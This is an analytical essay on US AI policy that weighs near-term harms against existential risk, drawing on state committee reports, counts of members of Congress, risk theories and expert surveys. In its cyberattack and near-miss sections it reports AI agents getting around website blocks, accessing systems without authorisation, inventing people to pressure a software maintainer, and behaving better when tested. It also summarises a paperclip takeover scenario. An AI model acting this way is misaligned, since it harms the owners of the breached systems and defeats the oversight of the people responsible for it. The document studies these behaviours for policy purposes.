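Connecticut residents gained new privacy rights on 1 October 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026). The rights cover AI, facial recognition, genetic data, data brokers and "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal data to set an individual's price. Most of these practices existed before chatbots, but AI makes them cheaper and more accurate. It also creates a new kind of sensitive record, because people may tell a chatbot things that no data broker could have bought ten years ago. This is why the Character.AI sale alarmed so many states.

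Congress has acted on sexual deepfakes through the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Illinois Attorney General notes that attorneys general from both parties demanded in 2026 that xAI stop its chatbot Grok from producing such images. New York has addressed a milder form of deception by requiring advertisers to label AI-generated people who appear in place of actors (Associated Press, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, 2026).

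Much of the enforcement against AI-assisted deception has used older laws. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined a political consultant $6 million over calls in which a cloned voice of Biden discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in their primary. The commission relied on a law against disguising a caller's number, which would have applied equally to a human impersonator.

### Jobs and electricity

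Policymakers often talk about job losses but have passed fairly weak laws on them. Federal law makes larger employers give notice of mass layoffs. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have also had to state in those notices whether AI was involved, as Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. This could help officials count layoffs that involve AI, if employers answer honestly. It won't prevent layoffs, and the notices don't cover people whom companies never hired. Connecticut's new laws also deal with AI workforce development, according to Lockhart (2026) in *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1*.

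People object to data centres whether or not they have any opinion about AI. A household may worry about its electricity bill or a power cut. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to deal with both. The law requires very large new users of electricity, including data centres, to contribute to the cost of connecting them to the grid, and it lets the grid operator make them cut their consumption in an emergency.

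### Why these harms come first

All of these problems have victims who can ask their representatives for help. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Legislators find it hard to tell a bereaved parent that working on another problem has a higher expected value, and most would think it wrong to say so.

Committee jurisdiction also affects priorities. In the House, bills on consumer protection usually go to Energy and Commerce, those on lending to Financial Services, and those on the workplace to Education and Workforce. Each committee already has staff who know the field and agencies to oversee. No standing committee is responsible for human extinction, and a bill on loss of control could plausibly go to the committees on commerce, science, homeland security or the armed forces, which makes it easier for each to leave the subject to the others.

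Existing statutes make near-term harms easier to act on. An attorney general who thinks a chatbot has deceived customers can sue now under a law passed decades ago. The Fair Housing Act dates from 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act from 1974, and neither has an exception for software. An official who fears losing control of AI usually must first persuade a legislature to create new powers.

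Elections also reward quick results. House members serve two years, and a representative who helps to prevent a disaster in 2040 will get no credit for it in 2028. Short terms are only part of the explanation, though, because some people who fear an AI catastrophe think it could come within a few years, which is inside a senator's six-year term. A senator who believed them would have good reason to act, so the main obstacle in that case is probably doubt about the risk itself.

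This explains why a conscientious official might deal with near-term harms first without having compared them with the risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the harms are bigger.

### What state AI committees wrote about

The best systematic evidence of policymakers' priorities comes from the study by Migineishvili and colleagues. They searched for AI committees in all 50 states and found 31, of which 18 had published a report. These committees study AI for a governor or legislature and recommend how to respond, so their reports include concerns that never reach a bill.

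The researchers coded every risk that each report mentioned, however briefly. They compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents in human–computer interaction and related fields. The table gives the share of state reports and of research documents that mention selected risks.

| Risk | State committee reports | Research literature |
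|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 50% | 33% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 50% | 51% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
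| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 16% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 0% | 48% |

With only 18 reports, each one counts for more than five percentage points. The 16% for cyberattacks and mass harm therefore means three reports. (The paper's running text has 13%, which no whole number of reports would produce.)

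The committees and the researchers are close on discrimination, fraud and jobs. They differ sharply on AI pursuing its own goals, a risk that none of the 18 committees mentioned. Chance is a poor explanation for that omission. If each committee had independently had a 48% chance of mentioning the risk, the probability of all 18 leaving it out would be about 1 in 130,000.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees. The repository draws on documents written to classify AI risks, and these naturally include more risks than a task force report that also covers schools and farming. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry, which could explain why the committees' percentages are generally lower, but not why they match the repository's percentage for discrimination and fall to zero for AI with its own goals.

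The age of the reports is a bigger limitation. Vermont's is from 2020, at least twelve others are from 2023 or 2024, and the most recent is from 2025, so all of them came before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in 2026. The zero is good evidence of what state policymakers thought about during the first two years after ChatGPT, but weak evidence of what they think about now.

The committees also neglected several risks unrelated to extinction. Only three reports mentioned concentrated power, and only three mentioned environmental harm, although data centres have since become a major state issue. The committees focused on harms to individuals that a company or agency could fix, for example by testing a system for bias, and gave less attention to changes in who holds power. So policymakers and effective altruists differ on more than whether to put present or future harms first.

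The committees were interested in AI's benefits as well as its risks. Fifteen of the 18 gave responsible governance as a reason for their work, eleven gave economic growth, and ten gave better government services. The researchers scored how thoroughly each report covered benefits and risks in nine areas, giving up to two points for benefits and two for risks in each area. In health, benefits got 23 of a possible 36 points and risks got 17. In agriculture, no committee mentioned any risks.

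The makeup of the committees' outside advisers may be part of the reason. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups. Committees across the states recommended AI education, human oversight and risk assessments, and the Texas committee wanted assessments to be mandatory for high-risk uses. But the reports largely left out the option of slowing or refusing AI adoption. Some civil-rights advocates want that option for particular uses, such as facial recognition, and some effective altruists want it for frontier models.

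### Two counts of Congress

More recent evidence comes from two attempts to count what members of Congress have said, both of which used AI models to do most of the reading.

The first, from January 2026, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for statements about AI by each member of Congress, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to score them. Roughly 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members, more than a quarter of the total. The members most worried about existential risk were mostly Democrats, with exceptions such as the Republican senator Josh Hawley.

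In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) graded the members of the next Congress on how seriously their statements treated catastrophic risk. It gave an A or B to 42 senators and 120 House members. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, got an A, and Schumer got a B. Claude did the first round of grading. Amram then checked the grades of nearly all the senators, but checked the House less thoroughly.

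It would be tempting to say that concern in Congress rose eightfold in ten months, from 20 members to 162. The counts can't support that, because they measured different things:

- The January count asked who takes AGI seriously, and a member could qualify by wanting the United States to build it before China does.
- The November count asked about catastrophic risk, so a member who fears engineered pandemics could qualify without expecting AGI.
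- The scoring rubrics were different, and so was the membership, since an election came in between.

Concern probably grew in 2026, given how much more public the subject became, but the size of the increase can't be determined from these figures. In Amram's count, 42% of senators qualified, compared with 28% of House members. This may be because longer terms allow senators to worry about longer-term problems, or because senators make more public statements, which gives a search more to find.

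Neither count shows what members of Congress would put first, because a senator can get a good grade for one strong statement about catastrophe and still spend the year on child safety. Laws and lawsuits are better evidence of priorities, and most of them still concern near-term harms.

### Competition with China

Many policymakers also want to keep the United States ahead of China, a priority that belongs to neither agenda. Trump called his 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In the January count, most members who talked about AI brought up China, and the most conservative were more likely to talk only about China. About a third of the members who seemed to take AGI seriously were worried mainly about losing the race to China. Nancy Mace, a Republican representative from South Carolina, said that if America falls behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

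That argument can defeat proposals from either agenda. If speed matters most, a bias audit for hiring software and a safety test for a frontier model are both delays. But it is stronger against some rules than others. The United States could well lose its lead if it paused the training of frontier models for a long time, but it is hard to see how China would gain from a rule requiring Connecticut employers to fill in an extra line on layoff notices.

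Fear of China can also help both agendas. In January 2025 Texas banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from state government devices, partly to protect data, so on that question privacy advocates and China hawks wanted the same thing. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe support those controls because fewer developers can then train the most powerful models. They also want AI companies to guard their models against theft. A senator who wants to beat China may agree with them on both points but still vote against any law that would slow American companies.

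## Can near-term and existential risks be separated?

Near-term and existential risks can be separated only in part. "Near-term" describes when a harm happens and "existential" describes how bad it is, so a risk can be both. Some cases clearly belong to one agenda: a chatbot that encourages a teenager to starve himself is a near-term concern, and a superintelligence that kills everyone is an existential one. Many of the risks that now occupy governments fall somewhere between. When an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) breaks into a government website, the break-in is a present harm and also a small case of the behaviour that people who fear loss of control have warned about.

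### Four questions under one label

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" and found that the words ran four questions together:

1. Which AI abilities cause the harm, those of current systems or those of much more advanced ones?
2. When do the effects on society occur?
3. How certain and well understood is the harm?
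4. How severe is it, and how many people does it affect?

Each answer is a matter of degree, and answering one question doesn't settle the others. Lending software that unfairly rejects applicants uses current technology, but the effects could last for generations if the applicants' families never manage to buy homes. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting such cases, in which today's AI has very long-lasting or irreversible consequences. Job losses are usually classed as a near-term risk, but nobody knows how large they will be.

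Confusing these questions has led people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it would come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible at the time. The computer scientist Andrew Ng expressed a similar doubt when he compared the fear of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

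Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the main tension is between certainty and severity, because anyone who wants to work on the largest harms usually has to accept more speculation. Moral views also affect priorities, so someone who thinks the worst-off should come first will probably work on AI and social justice, however likely extinction is.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, had already called it a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. They advised people with long-term concerns to pay attention to present policy, because the rules and working relationships that form now could affect what happens later. They also suggested that people with short-term concerns could use the other group's forecasting. This gives the two groups good reason to work together, but it leaves open whether present harms can themselves lead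 to an existential catastrophe.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that they can. Most writing on AI and extinction is about what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, the risk of one abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Ord, for example, defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in sum. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment follows this pattern:

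1. A company gives a superintelligence a harmless-sounding goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
2. The system acquires more computing power, which would help with almost any goal.
3. The extra power makes it better at acquiring resources, and each round leaves people less able to stop it.
4. It gains control of factories, power grids and other systems that depend on computers.
5. It eliminates people, because they might switch it off and because it can use the resources they need.

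Accumulative risk works differently. Many smaller disruptions weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor. The illustration is an imaginary world in 2040:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and mass surveillance has eroded trust.
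2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents.
4. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Disinformation has divided people so deeply that governments struggle to restore order or coordinate a response.
5. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation collapses for good.

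State legislators and attorneys general already work on much of what comes before the blackout. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of them are reducing existential risk without intending to. Kasirzadeh's view contradicts that of Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on biased AI, because hers were not "existentially serious".

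One of two objections Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a collapse could spread everywhere, much as COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. That is a good reason to expect a global collapse but no reason to expect a permanent one. If a collapse killed half of humanity, four billion people would be left, about as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. To count as existential, the collapse must also prevent the survivors from rebuilding, and the 2040 story gives no reason why they couldn't.

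The other objection is that nobody could track or predict how so many small harms interact. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and that regulators could watch for critical thresholds as they do in finance. But Kasirzadeh leaves finding those thresholds to later research, so regulators would not yet know what to look for.

The example also relies on a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which is a catastrophe in its own right. Anyone worried about catastrophic risk would want to prevent it even in a healthy society. The earlier harms matter only to the extent that they make the attack more likely or recovery harder. It is easy to believe that distrust of official information during an emergency would do this, but much less clear that biased hiring software would. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications.

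An effective altruist would want to know how large the contribution is. Suppose the chance of an accumulative collapse that kills everyone is 1%, and a programme against disinformation removes a thousandth of that chance. The risk of extinction then falls by 0.001 percentage points, which saves 80,000 present lives in expectation. The weaker version of the earlier hypothetical billion-dollar AI safety project saves as many. If the programme removes only a millionth of the chance, it saves 80. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The accumulative hypothesis therefore gives effective altruists a reason to study near-term harms, but not yet a reason to fund work on them ahead of technical safety.

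Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version, in which the accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that is not existential. This version is much easier to defend because it doesn't require a collapse to be permanent, and it is enough to interest most governments.

### Attempts to reconcile the camps

The dispute drew wide public attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and too little on harms the industry was already causing.

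That December, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argued in *Views on AI aren't binary* that many people fit neither of the stereotypes behind the dispute. The stereotypical "Ethics" researcher sees AI harms as social problems, thinks the technology is overhyped and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical "Alignment" researcher sees a technical problem, believes the hype and worries mainly about extinction. Bristow and colleagues also object to the labels "near term" and "long term", because bias will persist for the foreseeable future and AI that people can't control might do serious harm within a decade.

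They do find that the two sides differ in both their predictions and their values. The Alignment side thinks developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while the Ethics side thinks this is very unlikely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. Alignment researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Either difference could keep the two sides in disagreement even if the other were resolved. Loi and colleagues, for instance, take risks on every timescale seriously and still reject longtermism.

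Some academics have proposed settling the argument with ordinary corporate risk management. A risk manager places each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. Discrimination by AI systems is extremely likely and has a moderate impact compared with extinction, while runaway AI is unlikely but its impact would be enormous. The manager then chooses whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Competent boards address both kinds of risk, as when a chemical company prepares for a spill next month while also planning for the failure of its whole business model.

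This is a useful answer to anyone who thinks a government must choose a single AI risk to work on, but it helps less with setting priorities. The two sides disagree about where runaway AI belongs on the grid, and the grid doesn't show how to weigh likely, moderate harm against an unlikely disaster. Multiplying likelihood by impact would produce an answer, but that is the expected-value reasoning that many critics of longtermism reject. Some of them also consider putting numbers on such risks to be a political decision in itself.

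Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, instead called for a wider idea of safety. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House office that wrote the blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They argued that the technical work then dominating AI safety was inadequate, and noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats an AI system as part of the larger social systems around it (Lazar, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*). In November 2023 Lazar helped to organise a two-day meeting at Stanford where safety researchers talked with researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024).

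The two sides may not need to agree on a definition of safety. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, suggest that they could use what lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Whether they can reach one depends on the risk.

### Five cases

The table gives rough answers to Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions for five risks. The first two risks belong to both agendas. Both also include concentrated power but differ on remedies. The last two risks remain mostly near-term.

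| Risk | AI abilities needed | When the harm occurs | Certainty | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by AI agents | Current | Now | High for small incidents, low for large ones | Long failure of essential services |
| Help with biological weapons | Current or somewhat better | Possibly soon | Disputed | Mass deaths, perhaps extinction |
| Concentrated power | Current, but more advanced for the worst result | Gradually, perhaps permanently | High for the trend, low for its end point | Permanent worldwide tyranny |
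| Mass job loss | Current and more advanced | Mostly in the coming years | Low as to size | Widespread poverty and unrest |
| Chatbots and minors | Current | Now | High that some users suffer, disputed as to cause | Deaths of individual users |

**Cyberattacks by AI agents.** Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show why this risk is hard to assign to one side. In June, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model to find information about public spending on medicine. The model tried a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the site blocked its requests, the model got around the blocks, read files that were not public and wrote to the server. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model "didn't accept no for an answer" (*Press conference*, 2026). He said that investigators did not believe it had reached any personal information.

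Both sides responded slowly. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not report it until 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set up a government taskforce. OpenAI later apologised and promised its own task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

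The other incident took place during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

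Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, about 21% of the 43 runs that used the model. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models did nothing of the kind in 44 runs. These rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' cybersecurity filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes broke the rules when they had everything they needed to follow them.

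AISI later replayed the incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that Mythos 5 often went ahead with the attack even when it said, under separate questioning, that attacking would be harmful. This is a problem for developers who rely on asking a model what it thinks is acceptable.

A privacy official and someone who fears extinction can both be alarmed by these events without agreeing on what, if anything, they prove about extinction. The official is concerned about unauthorised access to government files and a company that took months to report it, while the other person is concerned about systems that got around restrictions to finish a task when nobody was watching. Both would want prompt reporting and better monitoring. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that incidents like these have rattled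 policymakers and raised questions about liability and disclosure.

The incidents also support Lazar and Nelson's wider idea of safety. The models behaved badly, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and in Australia the warning sat in an inbox for a day and a half. A careful person stopped the malicious code.

AI help with biological weapons is a near-term risk in that current or slightly better models might be able to provide it, but no AI-assisted pathogen has yet caused mass deaths. Officials have taken the risk seriously anyway, and Biden's 2023 executive order listed weapons first among the dangers of powerful models. So policymakers will sometimes act on a severe harm that hasn't happened, at least when they already know the type of threat and have agencies to deal with it. The distinction between catastrophic and existential outcomes matters less here, because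 the same safeguards on models and laboratories would help against both.

AI could give a few companies or governments control over information, work and surveillance. Civil-rights advocates already object to this concentration of power, and anyone who accepts Bostrom's definition of existential risk has to worry about a permanent dictatorship. But few of the state AI committees mentioned the risk, so most policymakers had not made it part of their agenda.

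Remedies for different AI risks can conflict. People who fear loss of control often want only a few closely supervised developers to train the most powerful models, while people who fear concentrated power may want many developers, including small companies and universities. Someone who worries about both has to decide which danger is worse, and knowing when each might occur doesn't help much.

**Mass job loss.** State committees and AI researchers both worry about jobs, but unemployment alone is not an existential risk. A government can tax the companies that gain, support the people who lose, and correct its policy if the first attempt fails. Job loss becomes part of the existential agenda only if it leads to a further problem, such as concentrated power, which could happen if people whose labour nobody needs also lose the means to make governments listen to them. Anyone who doubts that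 job loss would lead to such a problem will see it as a near-term one.

Near-term and existential risks are easiest to separate in the case of chatbots and minors. The lawsuits over children's deaths don't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. The risks are technically connected, since a company that can't stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm may also struggle to control a more capable system. But the most direct remedies, such as keeping children off a service or limiting what a chatbot may discuss with them, would do almost nothing to prevent loss of control. Solving loss of control wouldn't necessarily protect children either, because a company with perfect control over a chatbot could still design it to keep lonely children talking.

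## What does each side accept as evidence?

People who work on near-term harms mostly rely on evidence of past harm, such as unequal results for different groups, audits, complaints, court findings, and counts of deaths or losses. People who want to prevent an existential catastrophe can't wait for that kind of evidence, so they use causal arguments, expert surveys, forecasting tournaments, near misses, and laboratory tests of AI models. Evidence of past harm is usually stronger, but it is less complete and more open to dispute than people often assume.

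### Measured harm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the software used medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study is among the strongest evidence of harm because it measured a disparity, found its cause and showed how to fix it.

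They could do this because they had the data, which outsiders often lack. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software, but *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit means that an employer broke the law.

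Even complete data may not settle whether a system is unfair. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, for a reason that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017:

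false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a tool labels high-risk reoffend, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders. If half of one group reoffends, the tool wrongly labels 40% of the members who don't. If 30% of the other group reoffends, it wrongly labels 17% of the members who don't. An auditor can measure all of these rates, but someone still has to decide which ones should be equal across groups.

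Complaints and lawsuits have a different weakness in that most never produce a finding, as with the cases Character.AI settled. In May 2025, a federal judge let job applicants over 40 bring age-discrimination claims as a group against Workday, which sells hiring software, but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

### Harms that are hard to count

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some people in any group that large are suicidal, and the estimate doesn't show whether the chatbot made them worse, helped them or made no difference. A court can examine one death in detail, but that doesn't establish how common such deaths are.

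It is also hard to measure how much fraud involves AI. Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but victims often can't tell whether the scammer used AI. Applicants rejected by a biased tool may never learn that a tool was used. Some harms, such as the loss of dignity in being judged by a machine, have no natural unit. Policymakers who take these harms seriously would have to act without a reliable count.

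More data may not help if people disagree about what the harm is. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. In one comparison, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion-chatbot company Replika, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner should count as the good those measurements were supposed to capture, but he did not contest the measurements themselves.

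On existential risk, Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they differ over how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an odd sample, and they may not give their real reasons on air. Still, the result suggests that evidence could in principle settle much of the argument about extinction, whereas some of the argument about companion chatbots is about values. The evidence on extinction might, however, arrive too late to be useful.

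### Arguments, tests and near misses

Causal arguments can cover events that have never happened. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent because the mechanisms that concern him would appear in more capable systems. But a weakness in any step of such an argument weakens the whole argument.

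Laboratory tests are the obvious way to check the steps. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to expose bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each has shortcomings. One common problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models, disagreed mainly on this point with an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in March. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that when companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

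Rare behaviour is also hard to detect before release. OpenAI tries to predict how a model will behave by simulating its use. According to *the perilous state of frontier ai* (2026), a post on an EA forum, this method cannot detect behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled a billion messages a day, behaviour slightly rarer than that could occur almost 5,000 times a day.

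Near misses happen outside simulations, but investigators have to find them and can miss some at first. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing material for an outside review by METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed and discovered a fourth case, from January, among them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

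People also read the same near miss differently. In these four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best explained by the faulty set-up and did not point to misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The technology writer Glyn Moody calls the usual alternative description, "rogue", an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues (*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, 2026). A near miss is good evidence that a safeguard failed, but weaker evidence about why the model acted as it did, and weaker still about whether a future model could defeat every safeguard at once.

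### What surveys and forecasters estimate

The best-known estimates of the probability of catastrophe come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the group's late 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those invited. The wording of the questions about extinction varied between respondents.

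The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding method in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them in AI. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, exchanged reasons with other teams and revised their numbers. Because nobody could be rewarded after extinction for predicting it correctly, the organisers rewarded people on the most distant questions for predicting what other participants would say. In 2023 the institute also had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend about eight weeks trying to find the source of their disagreement.

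The newest figures are the least representative because they come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports the opinions of people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
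| About 660 others in the same survey | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| About 660 others in the same survey | The outcome in the first row, within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
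| 11 worried participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Median 20% |
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Harvard event audience, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if development continues unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |

The median in the second row is suspect because it is twice the median in the first. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the probability in the first row. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large, so the wording probably led them to think of different things. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction,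 according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

The format of a question can greatly change the answer. In an experiment with members of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people for a percentage and others for odds of "1 in X", with examples of rare events for comparison. The median estimate was a few per cent in the first group and less than one in ten million in the second. Experts' answers are presumably steadier, but the result is a reason not to treat a round number like 5% as a measurement.

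Individual estimates vary even more, from Yampolskiy's 99% to LeCun's effectively zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a treaty, quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20% and Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25%. Amodei was talking about something going badly wrong for civilisation, which need not mean extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people who give a probability of "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general.

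All the large surveys predate the AI systems and incidents of 2026. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from superintelligence at about one in three. Expert worry therefore predates ChatGPT, but the surveys' samples and questions differ too much to establish a trend.

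For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people to ask how far they agreed with nine statements, and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These views are compatible, and some respondents must have held both, since the figures add up to more than 100%.

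Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to Bostrom's point that AI systems with different goals would share reasons to stay switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. That may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The comparison with safety researchers is weaker than it looks, because only seven of them seem to have answered. Every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths.

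### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

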